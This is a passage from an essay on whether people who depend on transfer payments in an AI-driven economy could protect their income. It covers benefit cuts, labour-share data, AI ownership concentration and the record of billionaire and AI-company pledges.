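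The government's second retreat concerned disabled people. In March 2025 it proposed stricter rules for the Personal Independence Payment, which helps with the extra costs of disability. About 800,000 people would have received less by 2029–30. More than 120 Labour MPs, enough to defeat the bill, signed a motion to block it. Ministers first promised to spare existing claimants, and then, on 1 July, dropped the new rules shortly before the vote. They said they would wait for a review due to report in autumn 2026.

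This case is encouraging because disabled people succeeded even though they are a minority and, on average, vote somewhat less than others. They did so because MPs sympathised with them or feared losing their seats, and because changing the rules required a vote in Parliament.

One important cut did go through. Universal Credit, the main benefit for people with low incomes, includes an extra sum for those who are too ill to work. Since April 2026 this sum has been about £217 a month for most new claimants, while existing claimants still receive about £430. People who will fall ill in 2028 don't know it yet, so they can't lobby their MPs against the cut. A government could cut the household's payment in the same way, by keeping it whole for the parents and halving it for the child when she grows up.

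### What protected people and what did not

The table compares the six main cases.

| Payment | Recipients | Do they vote? | Universal? | Who can change it | Protected from inflation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Social Security | about 70 million | very often | nearly, among older people | Congress, usually with 60 of 100 senators | yes |
| US cash welfare | about 2 million, mostly children | rarely | no | Congress and the states | no |
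| Alaska's dividend | about 600,000 | yes | yes | legislature, or governor by veto | no |
| Iran's cash transfers | over 70 million at first | in restricted elections | nearly, at first | government and parliament | no |
| UK winter fuel payment | about 9 million | very often | nearly, among pensioners | ministers, by regulation | no |
| UK Personal Independence Payment | almost 4 million | somewhat less than average | no, but open to all incomes | government, with Parliament's agreement | yes |

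Having many recipients did not by itself protect a payment, and neither did being universal. Tens of millions of Iranians and almost every Alaskan lost much of what they had been getting. The group that lost most completely, American families on welfare, was small, poor and unpopular, and seldom voted.

Protection from inflation seems to matter at least as much as the number of recipients. Five of the six payments faced open attempts to cut them, and voters or their representatives defeated some of those attempts. But all four payments without automatic increases have lost value, including one that went to Britain's pensioners, who vote at higher rates than almost any other group. Voters are much better at resisting a decision they can see and blame on somebody than at forcing a government to act when its inaction harms them. Six cases are too few to separate the effects of five features,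 though, and the British cases are recent.

On this evidence, people without economic leverage can use their votes to protect a payment if many of them rely on it, it rises automatically, and cutting it requires a public decision by politicians who fear the next election. They are much less safe if they must win a new decision every year to keep what they have. The household would have fared better if the fund's rules had linked its payment to national income and required a parliamentary vote to change it.

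### If most people no longer paid in

Public support for pensioners also depends on people who still work. In *Flemming v. Nestor* the U.S. Supreme Court observed that many of today's workers can expect to be tomorrow's beneficiaries. Pierson thought German workers were unlikely to turn against pensioners because they knew they would be pensioners themselves one day. Many workers also have parents who would need their help if pensions fell. The owners of AI, by contrast, could be sure that neither they nor their families would ever live on the household's payment.

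Workers can also strike on behalf of people who have retired, or for their own future pensions. In 1995 French railway and other public employees stopped work for about three weeks, and the government dropped its plan to change their pensions. Votes sometimes succeed where strikes have failed. Huge strikes in 2023 did not stop France from raising its pension age from 62 to 64, but parliament suspended the increase in December 2025 because a minority government needed Socialist votes to pass its budget.

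If AI did most of the work, people living on transfers could outvote their opponents without the help of sympathetic workers. Suppose that out of every 100 voters, 25 are pensioners today and 90 would depend on the fund. Pensioners need at least 26 other voters for a majority, while the fund's recipients would already have one. In this respect, the record of pensioners understates what recipients could achieve by voting.

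In another respect, the British example overstates how well voters could protect their payments. Restoring the winter fuel payment cost about £1.25 billion a year, and dropping the disability cuts meant giving up most of roughly £5 billion in planned savings. Together, these two retreats cost less than 0.5% of public spending, so the government could find the money elsewhere. A fund that supported most of the population would be the largest item in the budget. If the government halved the fund's payments because the owners of AI had moved their profits abroad, voters could replace the government, but the next one would face the same shortage.

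From 2010, Greece depended on loans from other European governments and the International Monetary Fund, which demanded repeated cuts to pensions. Greeks voted out several governments. In a referendum in July 2015, 61% of voters rejected the lenders' terms. Within about ten days, the government accepted a similar programme because it could not pay its bills without the loans, and further pension cuts followed. Greek pensioners had many votes and plenty of sympathy at home, but they could not vote in the countries lending the money.

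## How far today's AI economy fits the argument

AI has not made large numbers of people redundant. In the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026. The number of unemployed people fell by almost a million over the same period, to about 6.9 million, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). The first of the argument's five steps, in which AI replaces most human labour, therefore remains a forecast. The other steps are harder to judge because some of what they describe began long before AI.

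### Jobs and what AI can do

A low unemployment rate can hide people who have stopped looking for work. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) reports that the US labour force shrank by about 1.04 million over the year. In the worst case, where all of those people wanted jobs and failed to find them, the unemployment rate would have been about 4.6%, much the same as a year earlier. But economists say retirement and tighter immigration may explain the decline, and the number of people outside the labour force who want a job has also fallen.

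US employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month from January to October 2026, up from 9,700 a month in 2025, though they cut 6,000 in November, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). The AI boom created some of these jobs. In October companies were spending on data centre construction at an annual rate of $105.2 billion, nearly double the rate a year earlier. Factories and construction firms together added almost 200,000 jobs in the first ten months of 2026, after cutting 117,000 in 2025. Construction workers have some leverage over AI companies while data centres are being built, but finished data centres need few staff.

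The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, study payroll records in their "Canaries" project. In August 2025 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. In August 2026 they put the gap at 19% but found no widespread displacement. AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic.

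Other studies find little or no effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) compared 25,000 Danish workers' answers about their chatbot use with official records of their pay and hours, and found no measurable effect on either by the end of 2024. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet spread. Both findings are compatible with the Stanford one, because a loss of junior jobs in a few occupations barely moves an average for the whole workforce. They also predate the AI systems of 2026.

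Those systems are the main reason to take the forecast seriously. METR, a research organisation that tests AI, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. It estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, could complete tasks of about three and a half minutes half the time. For a version of Anthropic's Claude that METR tested in early 2026, the estimate was at least 16 hours. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its own software in May 2026. But METR's tasks are mostly self-contained technical work, and few jobs consist only of that. Over half of the longer tasks that OpenAI's agents completed for its researchers still needed a person to step in.

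Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In January 2026 he agreed that this probably wasn't happening yet, though some readers had thought he meant that it was. He expects companies to take years to adopt what AI can already do. His prediction has until 2030 to come true, so today's unemployment rate doesn't refute it.

### A smaller share for workers

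The second step, in which income moves from workers to owners, has more support in current data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) put the US labour share at its lowest since the series began in 1947. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the bureau's first estimate for the third quarter, 53.0%, was also a record low, so the bureau had presumably revised the second-quarter figure upwards.

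The Commerce Department's slightly different measure, pay and benefits as a share of all income produced in the country, was 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

The fall began well before modern AI. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, discussed it in a speech at Yale in November. According to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market* (2026), he said the share stayed between 60% and 65% for decades after the Second World War, started to decline in 2001, and fell especially steeply in the past year. Changes in measurement explain part of this, but he saw a clear downward trend even after accounting for them. He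 blamed technology in general, the growing dominance of large companies and workers' weaker bargaining power.

Workers have not become poorer on average, but their pay has grown only about half as fast as what they produce, the combination that Autor and Kausik describe. Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.1%. Similarly, Fortune (2026) reports that economists at the Bank of America Institute say recent productivity gains have mostly become corporate profits.

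Even with a labour share of 53%, workers could in principle bring much of the economy to a halt. But few are organised to do so, since only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union.

### Who owns AI

Five American companies control most of the leading AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their strongest foreign rivals, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of the data centres that other companies rent. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced ones. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, supplies the machines that print the finest details on those advanced chips.

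Ownership is therefore concentrated, but no single company controls everything, and so far the owners compete. According to The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality* (2026), Barr said at Yale that vigorous competition had kept access to AI fairly broad. He thought smaller businesses could do much of what they need with less advanced models. But if a few firms came to dominate, he expected the wealth of their managers and owners to surge.

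Millions of people already own a little of the AI industry through pension funds and other savings. They receive some of the profits but have almost no control. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta with a much smaller share of its stock, because his shares carry ten votes each, so the other shareholders can't outvote him. Google's two founders have a similar arrangement.

The third step, dependence on transfers, would be limited if many families could live off what they own. Barr cited the central bank's 2025 survey of household finances, in which the richest 1% held nearly $60 trillion, about a third of all household wealth. The richest tenth held almost three-quarters and the poorer half held 2%. These figures imply total wealth of roughly $180 trillion, so the poorer half had about $3.6 trillion between some 67 million households, or around $54,000 each. If all of that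 wealth earned 4% a year, each household would receive about $2,150 a year. The actual income would be lower, because much of the wealth is in homes and cars.

The 40% of households in between had very roughly $800,000 each on average. At the same rate of return, that would bring in $32,000 a year, enough for some of them to get by. But wealth varies widely within this group, and a home produces no income while its owners live in it. If wages disappeared, at least half of American households would need transfers almost at once. Government transfers now supply nearly a fifth of Americans' personal income, mostly as pensions and health care.

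Musk's fortune equals about 2.3% of US national income, a slightly larger share than Rockefeller's. Amodei imagines AI companies and their suppliers earning about $3 trillion a year and being worth about $30 trillion, close to the country's current annual output. Rockefeller's case supports Amodei's worry only in part. The government sued Rockefeller's oil company, Standard Oil, and the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911, so a democracy could still act against the richest man in the country. But he became even richer as shares in the separate companies rose, and the country still needed most of its people's work at the time.

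### Countries that own almost none of it

Most people live in countries with no large AI company. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the industry, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15%. An Oxford University team found that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

In the Philippines, about 1.8 million people work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs, many of them for American clients. If those clients replaced them with AI from a Californian company, the workers could not strike against that company or vote in the elections that decide its taxes. Their own government could tax what the company sells in the Philippines, but the company would earn most of its profits elsewhere.

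Even a rich country may struggle to collect such a tax. Canada passed a 3% tax on the revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadian users. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and Canada dropped it within days, just before the first payments were due. Canadian voters could have replaced their own government, but they had no vote over the US government, which applied the pressure.

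People who depend on aid from another country are even more exposed. In March 2025 the US government announced it was cancelling 83% of the programmes run by its foreign aid agency, USAID. The people who received food and medicine from these programmes had no vote in the United States, and their governments had little they could withhold in response.

Some countries without leading AI companies have something the owners of AI need. The Netherlands and Taiwan could halt the supply of advanced chips, and the European Union could restrict access to several hundred million customers. Other countries can use published models that anyone can download and run. Developers cannot take back the downloaded copies, but running them still requires chips and electricity.

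### Where public money comes from

Drago and Laine treat a rise in companies' share of public revenue as the warning sign of the intelligence curse. The table gives approximate shares for the US federal government and the average OECD country.

| Source | US federal revenue, year to September 2025 | Average OECD tax revenue, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 51% | 24% |
| Payroll taxes and social security contributions | 33% | 25% |
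| Company profits tax | 9% | 12% |
| Everything else | 7% | 39% |

The two columns aren't fully comparable, because the OECD figures include state and local taxes, which in the United States fall more heavily on sales and property. Personal income tax also covers dividends and capital gains, so not all of it comes from work. Still, company taxes make up a far smaller share of revenue than the 30% or so that oil provides in Norway. By this test, neither the United States nor the average rich country has begun to resemble a rentier state.

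However, the test may detect the danger too late. The US labour share has fallen, while the share of federal revenue that comes from company taxes has stayed small. Company tax receipts fell by about 15% in the 2025 financial year, partly because a new law let firms deduct the full cost of equipment as soon as they bought it. A company that spends billions on chips can therefore have large profits and a small tax bill.

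Suppose a government taxes wages at 25% and profits at 10%. If wages are $60 of every $100 of income and profits are $40, it collects $19. If $10 then moves from wages to profits, it collects $17.50. The government would have less money to support its people just as more of them needed support, rather than becoming rich from AI and indifferent to them. It would still look healthy if judged only by its dependence on companies.

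### Influence in Washington

AI companies already spend heavily on politics. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Leading the Future, a campaign fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million that year to support candidates who want light and uniform rules for AI. These are small sums for the people involved. For someone with Elon Musk's $700 billion, giving $125 million is like a person with $100,000 in savings giving $18.

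The owners do not all agree about regulation, though. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour it. The industry does not always win, either. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although several large technology companies had wanted the ban. California has since made developers of the most powerful models publish their safety plans, and a New York law with a similar aim takes effect in January 2027.

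The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments from companies. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but no court can enforce the accord. An auditor might well expose a failure, and the bad publicity could hurt the company. But accountability also requires consequences, and the accord leaves those for Congress, the states or customers to decide afterwards.

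AI companies influence American policy, as banks and oil companies do, but none of this establishes that they control it, and politicians who defy them can still win elections.

### Leverage that people still have

Workers in critical jobs can still slow automation. In October 2024 about 45,000 American dockworkers went on strike and closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. Because the ports could not run without them, they won a pay rise of 62% over six years and, a few months later, a contract that rules out fully automated ports.

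Residents have leverage over data centres that does not depend on their jobs, because a company needs land, power and usually a permit, which the local council can refuse. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, counted $98 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. Many were only delayed, and the record rate of construction in 2026 suggests that companies found other sites. Residents also have much less leverage once a data centre is running.

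Amodei thinks much of this anger is misdirected. He calls data centres' water use a false problem and doubts that bans would address the real concerns. He may be right about the water, but refusing a permit is one of the few ways ordinary people can make an AI company negotiate. They could use it to demand money or guarantees as well as to block construction.

Employees of AI companies probably have the most economic leverage of all. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. But the employees used their leverage to restore their boss, and many of them held shares whose value depended on the outcome. Their leverage also may not last if AI takes over more of the programming and research that companies now need them for.

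### What people expect and want

Workers are less worried about losing their own jobs to AI than the public debate might suggest. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory where Jacobs works, supported the survey. About 37% of workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years. The figure was 40% for white-collar workers and 29% for manual and service workers, the reverse of what people feared from earlier machines. The Indian respondents answered online and were mostly urban graduates, so they do not represent their country.

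Americans are gloomier about jobs in general. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years. Gallup has found that most American workers distrust AI and fear for their jobs, according to Fortune.

Jacobs also asked workers what guaranteed income would persuade them to quit. A slight majority would leave for 80% of their salary, and about three-quarters would leave for 100%. A fifth would refuse even 120%. People who thought AI was more likely to replace them tended to accept less, perhaps because they doubted their jobs would last.

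Most workers say they would give up their work, and with it their economic leverage, for a secure payment. But the question described a guaranteed income and let them keep their health care, pension and paid leave. Workers were not asked how much they would want if somebody could later halve the payment. A fifth refused the offer, which suggests that even a guaranteed income would not make up for everything people lose with a job.

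Fear of being replaced by AI does not yet seem to be driving how people vote. Jacobs found no reliable link between expecting AI to take one's own job and supporting a right-wing or populist party. Many people who expected to be replaced still thought AI would create work in their industry. Those who expected it to destroy jobs there were much more pessimistic about its political effects, and in Britain they were also more likely to call the system rigged. Jacobs stresses that these are correlations, and people who already felt alienated may expect the worst from AI.

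The public seems to agree more about rules than about payments. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In a 2020 Pew survey, 54% opposed a basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult, but that was before ChatGPT, when few of them had reason to think they might need a basic income.

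## The case for relying on benevolent owners

People without economic leverage might still live well if the owners of AI chose to support them. Many players in dictator games give money to strangers who can't refuse or retaliate. Owners might find generosity much easier to afford than those players do, because if AI made them rich enough, they could keep everyone in comfort and hardly notice the cost.

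### A small share of a much larger economy

The blogger Scott Alexander makes this case in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), which addresses well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear they have only a few years left to get rich before AI makes everyone's place in society permanent. Alexander thinks a few owners are unlikely to capture everything, and that most people would be fine even if they did. He notes that Dario Amodei has promised to give away 10% of his wealth, and jokes that if Amodei ended up owning galaxies, the worst that could happen to you would be owning a moon in one of them.

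Alexander set out the reasoning more soberly in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 1% of national income would equal everything the country earns today, and if it grew a millionfold, 0.0001% would. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, so Alexander expects the rich and the government to redistribute 1% between them.

Laine did a similar sum for the whole world. He asked how much richer American billionaires would have to become before 1% of their wealth could provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. His answer was 16 doublings, which implies that they started with about $6.1 trillion:

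$6.1 trillion × 65,536 × 1% ÷ 8 billion people ≈ $500,000 each

Laine offers this as a concession, because poverty is not his main worry.

Both calculations are correct, but neither accounts for how long the growth would take. The table gives this time at different growth rates, assuming billionaires' wealth grows as fast as the economy.

| Growth per year | Years to grow 100 times | Years for 16 doublings |
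|---|---|---|
| 3% | 156 | 375 |
| 10% | 48 | 116 |
| 20% | 25 | 61 |
| 100% | 7 | 16 |

Amodei discusses growth of 10% to 20% a year. After a decade of 10% growth, the economy would be 2.6 times its present size, and giving everyone today's average income would take 39% of all income, rather than 1%. Generosity would therefore be expensive in the years when people first lost their jobs. Alexander's argument is much weaker for these people than for their grandchildren. He accepts that workers in the first industries AI transforms may have a very bad time, and that there may be a lot of them.

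### One generous owner may be enough

The case doesn't require most owners to be kind. Suppose there are 20 owners, and each has only a 10% chance of being generous enough to support everybody. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will do it is

1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

Such an owner would also win more gratitude and fame than money could otherwise buy, which might tempt even a vain one.

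However, a single donor would have to give more than 1%. If the 20 owners are equally rich, each has 5% of their combined income, so one of them would have to give away a fifth of his income to supply 1% of the total. That is a lot to ask after hundredfold growth, though trivial after millionfold growth. With only three owners, the chance that at least one is generous falls to 27%. And if all 20 have the same friends, investors and ideas about what people deserve, they may all be generous or none may be, and the chance could be close to 10%.

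Relying on generous owners also requires that they remain owners. *Against the permanent underclass*, a forum post, quickly dismisses the hope that the rich will provide for everyone, and argues that the rich would themselves be insecure. Rich Roman senators reduced many free farmers to dependence, but they relied on outsiders as soldiers, and new military elites eventually replaced them as the ruling class. Centuries earlier, the dictator Sulla seized the property of rich men on the losing side of a civil war and had many of them killed. The post predicts that whoever wins control of AI will likewise see other wealthy people as threats.

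One reader replied that a world run by superintelligent AI would have no equally capable outsiders to overthrow it. The writer answered that the danger comes earlier, while neither the old order nor the new one is secure. Borretti is more pessimistic in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, and expects machines to displace the billionaires along with everyone else.

Alexander agrees that gradual disempowerment, coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny group are serious concerns, but says they are mostly about democracy and freedom rather than personal poverty. So his argument doesn't include a way for the household with the halved payment to get a say.

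### Carnegie's libraries and Carnegie's steelworks

Amodei thinks today's rich have lost the sense of obligation that industrialists such as Andrew Carnegie had. Carnegie was a sincere donor. In an 1889 essay now known as "The Gospel of Wealth", he argued that a rich man should live modestly, hold the rest of his money in trust for the community, and give it away before he died. He also favoured heavy taxes on large estates. By his death in 1919 he had given away about $350 million, roughly nine-tenths of his fortune, and paid for more than 2,500 libraries.

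Three years after the essay, Carnegie's company broke the union at its steelworks in Homestead, Pennsylvania. The union had refused a pay cut, so Carnegie's manager, Henry Clay Frick, locked the workers out and sent for 300 armed guards. About ten people died in the battle that followed. The governor sent in the state militia, and the company reopened the works without the union. Carnegie was in Scotland at the time, but he had supported Frick's plan to run the plant with non-union workers. For the next thirty years, many steelworkers still worked twelve-hour shifts.

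Carnegie saw no contradiction between the libraries and the low wages, and he opened a library for Homestead in 1898. He argued in the essay that a large public gift did working people more good than the same sum divided among them in small amounts, which they would probably waste. A donor with his views might spend a fortune on the household's behalf and still refuse to send it $4,000 a month.

His example supports the claim that owners can keep very large promises, but it gives much less reason to expect that they will let other people decide what to do with the money.

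### What billionaires have given so far

The Giving Pledge is the largest modern test of such promises. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett founded it in 2010, and its members promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. The Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15* estimated that the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in the first year had given $206 billion. About 80% of that went to private foundations, which can hold money for years before passing it on.

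The researchers measured each signer's progress with a simple formula:

share given = gifts so far ÷ (gifts so far + remaining wealth)

By this measure, only one living couple from 2010, Laura and John Arnold, had kept the promise. They had given $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, so they had given away 62%. The 32 signers who were still billionaires had become 166% richer after inflation. Of 22 American signers who had died, the researchers say eight gave at least half and 13 gave less, which leaves one unaccounted for. Some of the estates were not yet settled.

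The researchers who made these counts have strong views. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) describes their institute as a progressive think tank, and the institute campaigns for higher taxes on wealth. Fortune (2025) notes that one of them, Chuck Collins, gave away his inheritance. Their verdict on living signers is rather harsh, because a signer who plans to give the money in her will has not broken her promise. The Pledge's interim head, Taryn Jensen, says that many signers have already met their commitments, according to Antena 3's *Peter Thiel se străduiește să-i convingă pe miliardari să renunțe*. The figures for signers who have died are more troubling, since most of them can no longer catch up.

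Support for the Pledge has weakened. Only four people joined in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Shibu (2026), in *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows*, reports that the investor Peter Thiel has urged about a dozen signers to withdraw, and that Larry Ellison of Oracle has "amended" his promise so he can also fund for-profit ventures. Buffett still considers the Pledge a success. The economist Cowen (2026) welcomes its decline in *Good Riddance to the ‘Giving Pledge’* because he thinks it was more about image than substance.

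People can certainly be generous without signing a pledge. *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026) reports an estimate that Soros has given away 76% of his fortune. But even a very generous donor can change his mind about who gets the money. Warren Buffett gave the Gates Foundation $48 billion over the years and then stopped. He is still giving his money away, but now to foundations run by his family, according to *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation, Warren Buffett is quietly* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Warren Buffett breaks from a 'lifetime' pledge to the Gates Foundation* (Lake, 2026) explains that he had described his support for the foundation as a lifetime pledge, and was distancing himself from Gates when he ended it. The foundation could not easily have avoided losing his gifts, and it had no way to make him continue.

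A harder test of benevolence is whether the rich already pay for things that would cost them little. Roshni Sahoo and colleagues estimated in *What Would It Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2025) that cash payments could nearly end extreme poverty for about 0.3% of world income a year. That is a little over $300 billion, or around 2% of what the world's billionaires owned in 2025. They have not paid it, although most could have afforded their share without changing how they live.

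Optimists can reply that 2% a year is still a real sacrifice, while 0.0001% would not be. They can also cite Amodei's observation that private giving and public aid have together saved tens of millions of lives in poor countries. Both points are fair, but the rich have taken only some of their many chances to do a great deal of good at small cost to themselves.

### What AI companies have promised

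Amodei and Anthropic's six other founders have each pledged 80% of their shares in the company to philanthropy. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, values the pledged shares at $79.4 billion, based on the price investors paid in the last private funding round. Anthropic also has a Public Benefit Fund, which holds shares worth about $50 billion and could give money directly to groups of people, including workers affected by AI.

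The founders' pledge is among the largest that any group of business partners has made, but it could not replace many wages. Divided among America's roughly 134 million households, $79.4 billion would give each a one-time payment of about $590. To pay every household $48,000 a year from a 4% return, the founders would need about 2,000 times as much.

In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. The founders can also give away nearly all of their wealth without losing control. Under the structure in the filing, they jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and each founder keeps a say as long as they keep 2% of the shares they owned when the company went public. Amodei wrote in January that people leading the AI boom should be willing to give away their power as well as their wealth, but so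 far he and his colleagues have made firmer plans for giving away their wealth than their power.

Anthropic justifies giving its founders control by saying they are especially well suited to protect its mission of benefiting humanity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The company also warns investors that it may make decisions that cost them money. Ordinary shareholders might well press for higher profits and smaller gifts. An independent trust will also choose most of the board, although the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The arrangement protects the founders from investor pressure whether their intentions are good or bad.

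When OpenAI started taking investors' money in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in and promised that everything above its caps would go to its non-profit parent. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* calls this about as socially responsible as an AI company can be, because most of the gains from an enormous success would have gone to the public.

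In October 2025 OpenAI removed the limits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth roughly $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It also kept the power to appoint the board. Altman had said earlier that year that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. OpenAI also said that it needed far more money than it had expected and that investors wanted ordinary shares.

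Suppose the limits would have let investors take $1 trillion in total (an invented figure). The table leaves out the right to extra shares.

| Profits over the company's life | Foundation's part with the cap | Foundation's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.8 trillion | nothing | $0.2 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| $30 trillion | $29 trillion | $7.8 trillion |

The new arrangement gave OpenAI's foundation something valuable immediately, and it is better for the foundation if OpenAI does only fairly well. The old cap on investors' profits would have been worth far more to the foundation if AI had taken over most of the economy, which is when households would need the money. OpenAI's owners gave up that promise years before anyone could have collected on it, when keeping it was becoming expensive.

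Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to pause the development of more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. The new version no longer commits it to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

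That could be true, and a company that admits it can't keep a promise is more honest than one that quietly ignores it. The pause also had nothing to do with payments to the public. But both companies weakened a commitment because their rivals had not made it, and neither change required anyone outside the company to become less kind.

### Rivals who give nothing away

Owners who give money away have less to invest in chips than those who don't. If this continued long enough, the generous ones might no longer own AI. Thezvi interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. A company in that position may believe it has nothing to give away.

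The effect depends heavily on the size of the gift. Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes and earn the same return, but one gives away 1% of her fortune every year. After 50 years she has 61% as much as her rival. If she gave away 10% a year, she would have less than 1% as much. Competition therefore doesn't rule out the small gifts Alexander has in mind, at least for several generations, but it would make the large gifts of the early decades much harder.

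If the race ends with a single winner, everyone will depend on one person's 10% chance of being kind and lose the advantage of having 20 owners. Optimists might also hope that the winner, no longer competing, would be free to be generous. A tax on all owners would work without ending the race, since none of them would fall behind by paying it. Amodei supports such taxes. He thinks private giving can help but that a problem this large will need government action.

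### Heirs, successors and changes of mind

Payments would have to continue long after the first owners had died or retired. If there is a 90% chance at each handover that the new owner will be as generous as the last, the chance that generosity survives ten handovers is

0.9^10 = 35%

Ten handovers might take 300 years for a family fortune, but they would take only 70 for a company that changed its chief executive every seven years.

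Mean owners can also have generous heirs. If one mean owner in ten had a generous successor, the tenth successor would have about a 55% chance of being generous, but that would do little for a household that had no income under the fourth. Still, *Philanthropy leader at Warren Buffett and Bill Gates’ Giving Pledge says children* (Fore, 2026) reports that many heirs are pressing their parents to give money away faster. A fortune that passes to several children also creates more potential donors.

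Companies can also plan for their founders' departure, as Anthropic has. If the group that holds the founders' votes has fewer than three of them left for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special voting share disappears, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust would then matter more. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains that even if someone who did not share Anthropic's mission gained control of the trust's special shares, directors would have to follow rules about the company's public purpose. These are serious precautions, but future directors would have to interpret what that purpose required.

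The best evidence on how much individuals matter comes from national leaders. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accidents after the Second World War. Such deaths come at roughly random times, so if a country's economic growth changes afterwards, the change of leader is a likely cause. Growth often shifted sharply after an autocrat died, but they found no such effect for democratic leaders. The effect was strongest where the autocrat had faced few checks, such as political parties or a legislature. China's growth, for example, averaged less than 2% a year under Mao and more than 6% after his death.

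Jones and Olken's finding partly supports the optimists, because it suggests that a good ruler can do more good when unconstrained. But the same freedom lets a bad successor do more harm. They studied the economic growth of countries, not the generosity of AI companies. If AI owners are at all similar to rulers, the household's income would depend much more on who was in charge than a pensioner's does today.

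### Owners who want obedience

Greater wealth would let rich people afford more generosity, but some also enjoy controlling others, and they could afford more of that too. An owner with a million times today's wealth could use a tiny part of it to support everybody and another tiny part to make them behave as he liked.

In 1914 Henry Ford roughly doubled his workers' pay to $5 a day, partly because so many of them kept leaving. About half of the $5 was a bonus for those whose private lives he approved of. Company investigators visited workers' homes and asked about their drinking, savings and marriages. Workers had some protection, because Ford needed them and they could find another job. People who lived on gifts from an AI owner would have neither advantage, and the owner could, for instance, halve the payments of anyone who criticised him.

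The usual argument for relying on benevolent owners is that cruelty is rare. If helping people costs almost nothing, everyone can live well under an owner who is only slightly more kind than unkind, and most people are probably at least that kind. Outright sadists do seem rare, but the argument is less convincing for owners like Henry Ford, who thought he was helping his workers when he had their homes inspected. A well-meaning owner with firm ideas about how other people should live might attach more conditions to help than an indifferent one.

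### Owners who stand in the way

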